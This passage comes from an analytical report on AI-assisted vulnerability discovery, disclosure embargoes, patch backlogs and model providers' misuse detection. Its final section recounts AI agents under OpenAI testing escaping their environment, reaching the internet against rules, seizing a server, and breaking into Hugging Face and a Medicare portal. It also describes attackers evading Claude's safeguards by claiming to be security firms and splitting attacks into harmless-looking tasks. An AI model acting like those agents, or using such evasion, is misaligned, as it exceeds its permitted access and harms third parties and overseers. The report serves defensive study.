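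AI's role in finding PHP2Shell is better documented than its role in either Linux case, although most of the evidence comes from companies with products to promote. The consultant in ITPro adds that a person at Calif decided where the model should look. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* quotes Amazon as saying it is still unknown how the attacker of 17 October learned of the flaws, and Xataka finds no evidence that AI explains how the attacker knew.

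| | Copy Fail | Dirty Frag | PHP2Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 23 March | 29–30 April | 11 August |
| Details or exploit public | 29 April | 7 May | 20–21 October |
| First public sign of attack | by 1 May | within 24 hours of disclosure | 17 October, an attempt on a decoy |
| AI in the discovery | yes, with a researcher | not established | yes, at three organizations |
| AI in the attacks | no evidence, and a public exploit was available | no evidence, and public exploits were available | unknown on 17 October, probable in many later attempts that failed |

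### When several people find the same flaw

The estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days a year comes from the research organization RAND in 2017. If *r* is the yearly chance that someone else finds a flaw, and the chance is the same every day, then the chance of a rediscovery within *d* days is

1 − (1 − *r*)^(*d*/365)

At RAND's rate, the chance is about 1.4% over 90 days. The higher rates in the next table are assumed, to show how the chance would grow.

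| Yearly chance of rediscovery | 5-day embargo | 71 days, as for PHP2Shell | 90-day embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.08% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0.9% | 13% | 16% |
| 95% | 4% | 44% | 52% |

If someone else found nearly every flaw within a year, a five-day embargo would still usually hold, but a 90-day embargo would fail about half the time.

PHP2Shell suggests that the old rate of 5.7% a year is too low for some flaws. At that rate, the chance of another party finding a given flaw within 13 days is about 0.2%, yet Wiz did so. OpenAI's discovery on 11 August is weaker evidence, because Calif was its partner and both were searching the same software with the same company's models. The findings also differed somewhat, since Tom's Hardware describes Wiz's finding as an additional vulnerability, and the researchers only later traced their findings to a common source.

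The Decoder summarizes a more extreme example from a blog post by Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare. In April 2026 Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop pay nothing, and learned that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks. If new finders had appeared at a steady rate over that period, even a five-day embargo would have had about a 70% chance of failing.

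We can't infer the general rate from one shop's flaw. Anand chose the example because it was striking, and a checkout that accepts a price of zero may be easy to find without AI. But a person who sorts reports of such flaws told Anand that similar reports now arrive in waves, within days of someone finding a flaw with an AI tool. This makes sense if many people use the same few models on the same popular software, because their searches would no longer be independent. Many people would find some of the same flaws, while other flaws would still be found by only one person.

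A single average rate would hide this, so an estimate for AI-assisted discovery would need to show the whole spread. It would also need to account for people who find a flaw and tell nobody. Vendors can count duplicate reports, but Anand asks how many finders stay quiet for each one who reports a flaw. The attempt of 17 October might have come from someone who stayed quiet, or from a leak, since researchers, PHP developers, security companies and government agencies all knew of the flaws by then.

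Leaks clearly did happen later. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that a consultant apologized for sharing the CVE identifiers on the forum Hacker News. The consultant explained that a contact, who had heard it from someone else, had said there was no embargo. Other leaks were already circulating. AI's only known part in this was helping to find a flaw so serious that many people needed to be warned.

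An attacker may need to know little more than that a flaw exists. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported that AI agents could find an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", well before the public patch (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). The developer Simon Willison commented that this speed appears incompatible with the way open-source projects use embargoes.

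A searcher can learn from a rumour, as from a patch, that there is something to find and roughly where. The formula above doesn't cover this, because it describes people who search without a hint. The chance of discovery would jump on the day a rumour starts. Every warning a vendor sends to prepare its customers therefore risks starting the search early.

Madhavapeddy's experience is one case, involving someone who knows this kind of software well, so it does not show how often a search based on a rumour fails. PHP2Shell offers a rough check. Amazon's decoys recorded new attempts about 11 hours after the CVE identifiers began to circulate, and at about 13 hours Fastly saw a tool named after the flaws. That would have been long enough for a search guided by a rumour. But Calif's video and perhaps the confidential advice had also leaked by then, and Fastly declines to guess what prompted any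 of the tools.

The three cases therefore show different weaknesses in embargoes. Rediscovery is a reason to shorten them, as Anand recommends, but the PHP team needed about ten weeks because the fix required major changes to the language's engine. With a shorter embargo, the details would have come out before the fix.

### What attackers have done with AI so far

The PHP2Shell attacks offer some direct evidence of people using AI to write exploits, though most of it concerns exploits that didn't work. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told ITPro that a large share of the proofs of concept in circulation were clearly generated with AI by people who lacked the expertise to make them work. A researcher at Pluto Security gave TechRadar a similar account. Some of these people will have been defenders or just curious, but anyone could copy the code and send it to a real server.

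This is very different from the laboratory results, possibly because the researchers in those tests were specialists who gave the models realistic test systems, money for repeated attempts and a way to check each result. Someone who asks a chatbot for an exploit and posts the answer has none of these. PHP2Shell was also unusually hard to exploit, which may explain part of the difference. Beek's observation therefore shows that access to a model does not remove the need for skill, but we can't infer from it what a capable criminal group could do with the same model.

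Anand's own experiment shows what a skilled person can do with a language model. After the makers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, released several security patches, Anand compared the old and new code and used a model to help build a working exploit. This took 30 minutes, while the same work used to take experienced people days. Like the tests by Anthropic and Epoch AI, this was a researcher's demonstration, not an attack.

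CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief, argues that AI analysis can now let less skilled attackers, who used to wait for others to publish an exploit, act within hours or minutes of learning the technical details. DonanımHaber reports this as a general statement about attackers. Moses does not claim that it explains the attempt on 17 October, when there was no patch or public notice to analyse.

Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator who now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, also believes that attackers have become faster. In an interview in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), he says that a proof of concept used to take a month or two to appear and another month or two to reach criminals' toolkits, but that each step now takes hours or days. He also says that attackers consistently exploit 5% or 6% of flaws, well above the roughly 1.5% to 2% that the public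 lists suggest.

The records do not support dating this change to the arrival of AI. Lbath and colleagues found that the median wait for public exploit code was already a day or two in 2020. If the wait was once a month or more, most of the drop came before language models could help.

The clearest known case of AI agents exploiting flaws in real systems began in a test. Lbath and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI used a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment, then attacked several systems, including those of Hugging Face. The case shows that AI agents can exploit flaws outside laboratory copies of systems, but it does not show that criminals have the same models, computing power and freedom from safeguards.

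Poireault reports that Moody's draws the same distinction. In its October 2026 report, Moody's notes that nobody has publicly documented a comparable campaign by real attackers on that scale. Attackers have used AI for other parts of an intrusion, as in GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that relied on Anthropic's Claude. There is still little public evidence that attackers have succeeded in using AI to turn a published fix into a working exploit.

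Some of this evidence may be missing because it is hard to collect. A victim's records usually show what reached the server, and a good exploit looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Investigators will tend to notice clumsy AI-made code because it is easier to recognize. They can identify better AI-made exploits only if they recover the attacker's files or a model provider finds the attacker's conversation with the model.

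### Why the statistics have stayed flat

The statistics could be flat because defenders are keeping pace, because few attackers use AI to write exploits, because the catalogues miss the change, or because writing exploits was never the main limit on attacks. More than one of these may be true.

Vendors seem to be keeping pace in how quickly they fix reported vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, with a growing share of serious ones, while the time from report to fix did not noticeably change. But these records may omit flaws that vendors have not yet fixed, so a growing backlog could be hidden.

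There is less reason to think that the organizations running the software have kept pace. Verizon and Qualys both found them falling further behind, although their data mostly cover 2025 and patching may have improved in 2026. Faster patching also wouldn't easily explain a flat time to first attack, since the first successful attack requires only one unpatched machine. It could explain a steady number of victims much better.

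It is more plausible that few attackers were using AI for this work. Moody's cites high computing costs and restricted access to the best models. The access argument is the stronger one for the period the statistics cover, because for most of that time attackers could not freely use the models that did best in the tests. The data from Lbath and colleagues end in mid-July 2026. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, and Z.ai did not release GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that broke into Firefox, until August.

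Cost is a weaker explanation, because a criminal group that collects large ransoms could afford what the successful exploits in the laboratory tests cost. Cost might keep attackers away from the hardest targets, such as Chrome, but probably not from most business software.

Capable models are also becoming easier to access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimates that open-weight models are now four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, down from six to ten months, according to Moody's. If restricted access has kept the statistics flat, they should begin to change as open-weight models spread.

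Catalogues miss some early attacks. Amazon found the 17 October attempt only when it searched its old decoy records, after the flaws had become public and its staff knew what to look for. A change of hours or a few days might also not show up in the KEV series, because CISA needs time to confirm each attack.

If AI had led attackers to exploit hundreds more new flaws soon after disclosure, at least some of the increase should have appeared in VulnCheck's longer list, which draws on many sources. But the number of flaws listed as exploited within a month of publication has barely changed. VulnCheck's staff might have reached the limit of what they can confirm, but the list's total count did grow.

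The remaining explanation conflicts with Murphy and Stone's argument that a shortage of exploit-writing skill has been the main limit on attacks. PHP2Shell gives reason to doubt that argument, because making an exploit work on a particular server was harder than obtaining one. Information about PHP2Shell spread widely, experts published exploits, and millions of attempts followed, yet few break-ins are known.

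The Copy Fail exploit was short, reliable and free, but an attacker first needed an account on the machine. Attackers also have to find targets, avoid detection and turn access into money. If those steps take most of their time, cheaper exploits will change the number of attacks only a little, unless AI speeds up those steps too.

Murphy and Stone may still be right about flaws without a public exploit, where an attacker has to write one. All three flaws described here had public exploit code within hours or days of disclosure, so they provide no evidence about that group. AI could make the greatest difference for flaws without public exploits, by giving less skilled attackers exploits they could not have copied.

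On present evidence, limited use by attackers and the difficulty of the later steps best explain the flat figures. The statistics are weak evidence about the models available since August, because they include very few flaws disclosed since then. A count using the follow-up period that Lbath and colleagues require could not include all the flaws published between September and November 2026 until mid-March 2027.

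### Data that would separate the explanations

Decoy servers are the best place to start because their owners can deliberately leave them unpatched. The time until the first attempted attack on a decoy then depends on attackers, not on how fast anyone patches. Comparing decoys with real break-ins would help distinguish between the explanations.

| Explanation | Attempts on decoys | Break-ins at real organizations |
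|---|---|---|
| Defenders are keeping pace | come sooner | do not increase, and organizations patch faster |
| Few attackers use AI for exploits | come no sooner | do not increase |
| Catalogues miss the change | come sooner | increase, although KEV times stay flat |
| Exploit writing was not the main limit | come sooner | do not increase, although organizations patch no faster |

Researchers would need to replay each recorded attempt against a real copy of the software to confirm that it could succeed. Otherwise, a flood of broken AI-made code would make attackers look faster than they are. Researchers would also need times to the hour from the same decoys in the same places over several years, because adding decoys would catch attempts earlier and make attackers appear to have sped up.

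The most useful comparison would be between flaws with and without public exploit code. For each flaw, an analyst would record when the fix became public, when the vendor released the patch, when the first public exploit appeared, and when the first working attack reached a decoy. If attacks on flaws without public code began arriving within a day of the fix, attackers would have to be writing their own exploits quickly. That would be much stronger evidence of AI use than another fast attack on a flaw like Copy Fail.

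Even then, a skilled group might have done the work without AI. Model providers could help settle this by comparing the exploit work on accounts they close with the dates of later attacks on the same flaws. Incident responders could add the tools and files they find on attackers' servers. This evidence could also cover groups that run open-weight models, whose use no provider can see.

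## Counting what AI discovery adds to the repair queue

AI can keep systems exposed for longer even if no attacker uses it to write an exploit. Vendors and researchers use AI to find flaws, and each flaw they find creates work, first for the vendor who repairs it and then for the organizations that install the patch. If that work grows faster than the capacity to do it, vendors release patches later and organizations take longer to install them. Large vendors have kept up so far, but maintainers who receive AI-generated reports in bulk have fixed at most about a quarter of the reported flaws.

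### The volume of 2026

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly number rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Six of the organizations that issue CVE records accounted for two thirds of the yearly increase: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, Microsoft, and the Linux kernel and Chrome projects. The share of records rated Critical or High in severity also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026.

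Microsoft publishes most of its patches on one day a month, known as Patch Tuesday. The technology site BleepingComputer compared the number of flaws fixed in each release with the year before, and IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%：微软 11 月共修复 1235 个漏洞，刷新历年同月修复数纪录* (2026) reproduces its figures:

| Month | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 159 | 112 |
| February | 63 | 59 |
| March | 57 | 83 |
| April | 126 | 165 |
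| May | 78 | 137 |
| June | 66 | 206 |
| July | 130 | 622 |
| August | 111 | 421 |
| September | 86 | 974 |
| October | 172 | 1,411 |

By July 2026, Microsoft had fixed more flaws that year than in any of the previous twenty years, according to the Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026). The initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, passes researchers' reports of flaws to vendors.

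Counts of the same release vary, but by much less than the totals have grown since spring. For September, The Stack's *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released* (2026) gives 974 by Microsoft's count and 997 by the Zero Day Initiative's. For November, Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives 1,093, while BleepingComputer's 1,235 also includes 142 flaws in the Edge browser.

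### How much of the rise is due to AI

CVE records alone don't show how much AI discovery adds to the repair queue. Records that name an AI system as a finder rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, but they still made up only 2.4% to 2.8% of all records in each quarter. If AI found no flaws beyond these, it would account for 4% to 5% of the year's increase in CVE records.

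The true share is probably much larger, because 57% of the 2026 records name no finder, and those that name a person may leave out the tool. A rare exception is the Windows flaw that attackers were already using when Microsoft patched it in October. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* reports that Microsoft credited three people, one of whom had used Anthropic's Claude. Even this credit doesn't show how much of the work Claude did.

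The pattern of growth gives some indirect evidence of AI's effect. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times in 2026, after growing at most 1.3 times in any year since 2019. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, rose only 1.6 times. Vendors could always read their own code, so Lbath and colleagues infer that AI-based discovery has helped them most. A vendor could also raise its count by publishing records for flaws it used to fix silently, but that would not explain the rise in credited finders from 3,987 to 10,326. First-time finders received 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% the year before.

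Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* gives several causes for its larger releases, including better automation and more outside researchers, and says no single model or change is responsible. It also says that Microsoft found a greater share of the flaws itself than in earlier months, many of them with AI. The number of fixes per release then grew almost sevenfold between June and October. More outside researchers could hardly have caused such a jump in four months, so AI probably caused much of it. Nobody has published the data needed to calculate what percentage.

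### How fast vendors repair reported flaws

The Zero Day Initiative gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw and publishes the dates of the report and the fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its cases, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time-to-fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. No case in the sample credits an AI system, so these figures measure how long other reports wait. AI findings do not seem to have pushed those reports further back in vendors' queues so far.

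The latest quarter has the highest median of the series, at 148 days, but covers only six weeks and 28 cases. A case that took 148 days and ended in October began in May or early June, just before Microsoft's releases jumped in size. The high median could be the first sign of a backlog, or it could be chance. It could also come from vendors clearing old cases, since a case enters the figures only when its fix comes out.

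A comparison between vendors also finds no slowdown in repairs. Under Anthropic's Project Glasswing, selected companies got early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compares how quickly these companies and others fixed flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative. The companies with access did not slow down relative to the others, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But the other companies had AI tools too, so the study measures only the effect of adding Mythos Preview. It includes only flaws that vendors have fixed and disclosed, and its author acknowledges that a shortage of repair capacity may affect the rest.

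Google's Chrome team has become faster at fixing flaws reported by outsiders. Its median time was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that name an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. These flaws may be easier to fix, or the reports may include better evidence. Either way, Chrome's results show that AI-found flaws do not have to take longer to fix than others when the owner has enough staff.

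### The reports that remain unfixed

To take account of reports that never lead to a fix, Lbath and colleagues also collected the share of reports that each of several programmes had seen fixed:

| How the reports arrive | Programme | Finds flaws with AI | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the owner's own work | OSS-Fuzz, automatic testing of open-source software | no | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
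| Curated | Project Zero, a Google research team | no | 376 | 93% |
| Curated | Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | yes | 87 | 94% |
| Curated | FuzzingBrain | yes | 62 | 58% |
| In bulk | syzbot, automatic testing of the Linux kernel | no | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| In bulk | Patch the Planet, run by the security company Trail of Bits | yes | 2,118 | 24% |
| In bulk | Anthropic, after review by a security firm | yes | 1,871 | 25% |
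| In bulk | Anthropic, sent directly | yes | 3,216 | 5% |
| In bulk | XBOW, an AI agent on the bug bounty platform HackerOne | yes | 1,060 | 12% |

The table omits owners who scan their own code with AI because they publish how many fixes they shipped, not the share of findings they fixed. Mozilla, Google and Microsoft each shipped many times more fixes than before, but these counts do not show how many known flaws remain unfixed.

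The gap between curated and bulk reports is large, but how they are sent is only one possible cause. Project Zero's reports from 2019 to 2021 had until February 2022 to be fixed, while some of the AI programmes' reports may be only weeks old. The programmes also search different software and find flaws of different severity. Some reports are wrong and will never lead to a fix. HackerOne's customers judged 72% of XBOW's closed reports to be genuine. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, confirmed only about 5% of the reports they received in 2025, whereas those of wolfSSL, an encryption library, confirmed 97% of the reports in their figures.

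Anthropic's two rows are somewhat more comparable because the findings come from the same company. Owners fixed a quarter of the findings that a security firm had reviewed first and a twentieth of those sent directly. Review probably helps, but the two sets may also differ in age and in which projects received them.

Syzbot shows that maintainers left most bulk reports unfixed even before AI started finding flaws. AI is now adding more of these reports. Anthropic's two programmes and Patch the Planet had sent 7,205 by early November, and about 6,070 remained unfixed. Some of these will be invalid or duplicates, but the rest are still zero-days.

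Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro had predicted this problem in May in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026). They argue that AI makes flaws cheap to find, but people still have to judge which ones matter, repair them and maintain the result. They propose measuring progress by the security improvements that maintainers accept per dollar and per hour of their work, not by the number of reports a model produces. The figures for bulk reports support their argument, but repair times at Chrome and the Zero Day Initiative do not. This suggests that repair is the bottleneck mainly where the people who find the flaws do not employ the people who fix them.

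AI is also making flaws easier to repair. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) cites research systems that produce plausible patches for over 80% of flaws in benchmarks, and commercial tools whose makers say developers accept 60% to 70% of their patches. But these results come mostly from flaws that were already easy to repair. For example, a project might have 80 easy flaws and 20 that require changes across the whole program. If an AI tool repairs 80% of the easy ones and none of the others, the queue shrinks from 100 flaws to 36, but the share of hard ones rises from 20% to 56%. The project is safer, but the remaining flaws take longer to repair on average. The PHP2Shell fix, which took about ten weeks, was a hard case of this kind.

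### A patching team with too much to install

Every released patch joins another queue at each organization that runs the software. An invented team can install 100 patches a month. It keeps up easily while it receives 90. If it then receives 180 a month, the backlog after *t* months is

*B*(*t*) = (180 − 100) · *t*

If the team installs patches in the order they arrive, a new patch waits *B*/100 months.

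| Months since the increase | Backlog | Wait for a new patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 patches | 24 days |
| 3 | 240 patches | 73 days |
| 6 | 480 patches | 146 days |

The number of incoming patches has only doubled, but the wait for a new patch has gone from almost nothing to nearly five months, and it will keep growing. The team's own statistics would be slow to show this because they leave out the patches still in the queue, which have the longest waits. After six months, the median wait for the 600 installed patches is about 41 days.

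Suppose attackers use 3 of the 180 flaws each month, which is close to the 1.5% to 2% of flaws that appear on public lists of exploited ones. If the team always installs those three patches first, it finishes them in about a day. Every other new patch then waits only slightly longer, 151 days instead of 146. The backlog stays the same length, but the team has removed most of the immediate danger.

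This works only if the team can identify those three. If it relied on EPSS scores and missed 42% of the exploited flaws, as in the European data, seven or eight of the 18 from those six months would stay in the queue with the other flaws. The team could move them up once CISA listed them, but attackers would already be using them by then.

The example also exaggerates the effect of Microsoft's large releases, because one update can fix many flaws. Splashtop's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) reports that 7 updates fixed 174 flaws in Office and 13 fixed 59 in SQL Server, Microsoft's database program. A team that installs updates without testing them may have hardly any extra work when a release fixes ten times as many flaws.

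Many companies test updates before installing them to make sure they don't break other software. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that security experts warn the large releases are straining the teams that do this testing. The concern is reasonable because an update that changes more code can go wrong in more ways. According to Tom's Guide, Microsoft had to issue an emergency patch to fix what its September updates broke. The simple queue fits best where many vendors send separate updates, as with network equipment and specialist business software.

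### More hay or more needles

Satnam Narang of Tenable thinks the number of flaws matters much less than it appears to. In CyberScoop's *Microsoft discloses two actively exploited zero-days among 974 vulnerabilities* (2026), Narang says AI is "creating larger haystacks, but it isn't finding more needles". The records support this so far. Microsoft's releases had grown much larger, but attackers were already using only two of the flaws in the July release, two in September, one in October and one in November. By mid-October, CISA had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its KEV catalogue that year, while Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000. Across all vendors, Krebs on Security cites about 95,000 new CVE records and 217 new KEV listings in 2026. CISA may still add more of these flaws to the catalogue.

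The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is more worried. In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, urged all organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across every kind of software. Whitehouse blames years of technical debt, meaning weaknesses that vendors left in their products because fixing them was not urgent. According to Computer Weekly, Whitehouse wrote that AI lets skilled people exploit these weaknesses quickly and on a large scale, so the industry faces a "forced correction". The NCSC also warned that organizations may have to give up old technology they cannot secure, The Record reported.

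Narang and Whitehouse can both be right, because Narang is describing how many flaws attackers use and Whitehouse is describing how much work defenders face. The number of patches has clearly surged, but it is still unknown whether this is causing organizations to fall further behind, because the patching data from Verizon, Qualys and Moody's all end before July.

When more flaws are reported, the ones attackers use can be harder to find even if their number stays the same, particularly for teams that sort by severity. Attackers were already using one flaw in Microsoft's November release. It was the only one rated Moderate, below 1,029 rated Important and 63 rated Critical, so a team working strictly by severity would have fixed it last. A careful team would have noticed that Microsoft had marked it as exploited, but flaws that attackers begin to use later have no such mark on the day of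 release. Microsoft's other labels can mislead too. In July the company listed the state of exploits for one SharePoint flaw as unknown, although the Zero Day Initiative had given Microsoft a working exploit.

Most of the extra patches may also be for the wrong systems. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti told Krebs on Security that 44% of this year's exploited flaws are in devices at the edge of a network and in tools for remote access or IT management. Organizations patch some of these systems very slowly. A small team that has to test hundreds of Windows fixes has less time for its firewall.

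### Whether the supply will run out

How long the surge lasts depends on how many flaws are left to find. Some practitioners expect a difficult but temporary period that ends once AI has searched the existing code. Others argue that fixing flaws one at a time will never catch up. In 2014, the security writer Bruce Schneier described the underlying question as whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. Each repair leaves noticeably fewer for attackers only if vulnerabilities are sparse; otherwise, an attacker can find another one.

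Research from before AI discovery supports both views. A 2005 study by Eric Rescorla found no clear sign that mature software was running out of flaws. A year later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found that fewer flaws were being discovered in the operating system OpenBSD after years of careful review. OpenBSD's developers are unusually strict about security, so other projects may not see the same decline.

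Lbath and colleagues find no sign in 2026 that the supply of flaws is running out. The number of CVE records was still rising in October. Where they could date the faulty code, reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent from July to October as in 2025. But this doesn't settle whether the supply is limited, because a first thorough search would turn up many old flaws either way. If it is limited, reports of old flaws should eventually fall even if people keep searching just as hard. Microsoft's smaller release in November isn't enough to show such a fall, since its August release was also smaller than July's and a record followed in September.

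Even if the supply does run out, backlogs will outlast the peak in discoveries. Lbath and colleagues describe a scenario in which discoveries of flaws halve every 10 to 24 months after the surge ends. If incoming patches began to fall at that rate after six months, the invented team would still receive more than it could install for another 8 to 20 months. Its backlog would grow from 480 patches to between about 790 and 1,210 before shrinking.

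## Estimating how fast model providers can stop misuse

While patches wait in those queues, a model provider could limit the damage by cutting off attackers who depend on its model. In the few cases with usable dates, the provider took from about a week to at least six weeks to notice that its model had been used in an attack. Some customers misused models for weeks with stolen credentials. No provider can cut off someone who runs an open-weight model.

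### What a provider can see

A provider can see prompts and answers and, when a customer connects the model to tools, the commands it issues and the results that come back. The speed and volume of the traffic can also be evidence of misuse. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers in GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that relied on Claude, sent thousands of requests, at times several per second, which is faster than any person could work. Far more data went into the model than came out as text, which helped Anthropic conclude that Claude was sorting through stolen information.

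A provider may therefore see an attack being prepared before the victim knows about it. But it sees the victim's systems only through what the tools send back and what the model reports, and those reports can be wrong. In GTG-1002, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic found about 30 targets and confirmed that the attackers had broken into a handful of them.

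Providers also cannot see each other's traffic, so if an attacker splits the work between companies, each sees only its own part. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist whose software compared findings from different AI models.

Even the provider's own records can identify the wrong person. Programs that use a model send an API key, a secret code the provider uses to determine which customer to bill. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them and mixing the campaign's requests with those of the keys' real owners. To the provider, this looks like an established customer whose habits have changed a little. If the provider disables a key, it also cuts off an innocent business, and the attacker can switch to another key.

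### Why exploit work looks like ordinary security work

Many companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. These testers search for flaws, write exploits and try them out, much as a criminal would. The people behind GTG-1002 took advantage of this similarity by telling Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own, and relied mostly on the free tools that penetration testers use.

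Sometimes the same person both reports flaws to companies and attacks them. One criminal in Anthropic's 2026 cases claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies, and had also broken into both companies and extorted them.

Another group in those cases did much the same work as a vendor's research team. Its Chinese-speaking members used Claude around the clock to search security products and network equipment for unknown flaws, and tested exploits on copies in their own laboratory. One of their automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. They also built working exploits for several families of network and security devices, though Anthropic does not say whether they developed any of these from a published fix. Checking their identities might not have shown whether their work was misuse, since one member had been an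 intern at a security company and was applying for a job at another.

A model that judges requests by their stated purpose will miss work of this kind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the open-weight predecessor of GLM 5.3. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose, but it never refused in 10 tasks that supplied a flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with the patch and asked for an exploit.

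Other evidence becomes clearer as an attack proceeds. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement (going from one computer to others inside a victim's network), but these accounts had the highest average risk scores. This is partly because the scoring gives extra weight to such activities, but the link still makes sense, because a model moving through a company's network is harder to explain innocently than one writing code.

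A provider that waits for lateral movement before acting will usually be too late to prevent the first intrusion, because the attacker has already broken in by then. If it acts on an exploit request alone, it will cut off some legitimate researchers.

The number of techniques an account uses doesn't help much in judging its risk either. Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts they rated as medium risk. GTG-1002 stood out because its software linked the steps into an attack that ran largely without people. Anthropic is developing ways to detect this pattern.

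### How long detection took in documented cases

Monitoring delay includes the time a provider takes to notice a possible sign of misuse, understand what it means, and shut off all the access involved. A faster alarm shortens only the first step.

Two of the three cases in the next table were accidents rather than misuse by customers. OpenAI was training or testing its own models when they broke into outside systems to look for answers to their tasks. These cases show how long OpenAI took to recognize an attack by its own model, but a criminal customer would have faced different safeguards and might have tried harder to hide.

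| Case | From the start of the attack until the company noticed | From noticing until it stopped the activity | What the attack had reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | not published | up to about 10 days | about 30 targets, with a handful of break-ins |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | 8 days | 1 to 6 days | administrator access to parts of the company's systems |
| Australian Medicare portal, 2026 | 44 to 74 days | the activity had probably ended | unpublished statistics and file names |

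Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign in mid-September 2025 and investigated it for ten days, banning accounts as it found them. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so the full monitoring delay is unknown, but the campaign had run long enough for its sustained activity to trigger detection.

Each step of the attack took hours. In one example, Claude needed one to four hours to scan a target, find a flaw, exploit it and look around inside, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. Copying and sorting a database took another two to six hours. Anthropic also found signs that the attackers had passed their access to other teams, who could continue without Claude after the bans.

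**Stolen keys.** The 2026 cases give a better idea of how long customer-side misuse can last, although they don't include exact detection dates. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for extortion, took an API key from one victim and used it for roughly three weeks to attack others, including a French retail chain. The hacktivist used stolen keys for a month and gained access to at least 14 of 42 targets. We don't know whether Anthropic or the keys' owners ended this use, but Anthropic did not stop it sooner.

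**Hugging Face.** OpenAI had several chances to intervene before this attack. Its models were taking a test that asked them to exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The timeline comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on the incident:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| around 26 May | staff see an agent using a shared server to exchange messages with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access |
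| 27 June | an alarm reports network scanning; staff trace it to the test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | after another alarm, staff find that agents have taken control of the server, and shut it down |
| 7 July | cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
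| 19 July | an alarm reports unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack and begins containment |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all use of the main model involved |

OpenAI received the first alarm two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff investigated and correctly traced the activity to the test, but did not recognize the danger. Counting from 26 June, when agents first took control of the shared server, OpenAI had an alarm within a day but took 24 days to begin effective containment.

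The attack moved much faster, with the agents going from running a command on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face noticed this attack before OpenAI did. The alarm of 19 July concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI connected the two the next day, after finding stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and exchanging information with Hugging Face. A provider may therefore need information from victims to understand its own alarms.

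**The Medicare portal.** On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed unpublished files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August and emailed the government on 10 September. That was 84 days after the breach. The harm was small, since Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the files held combined health statistics and internal file names.

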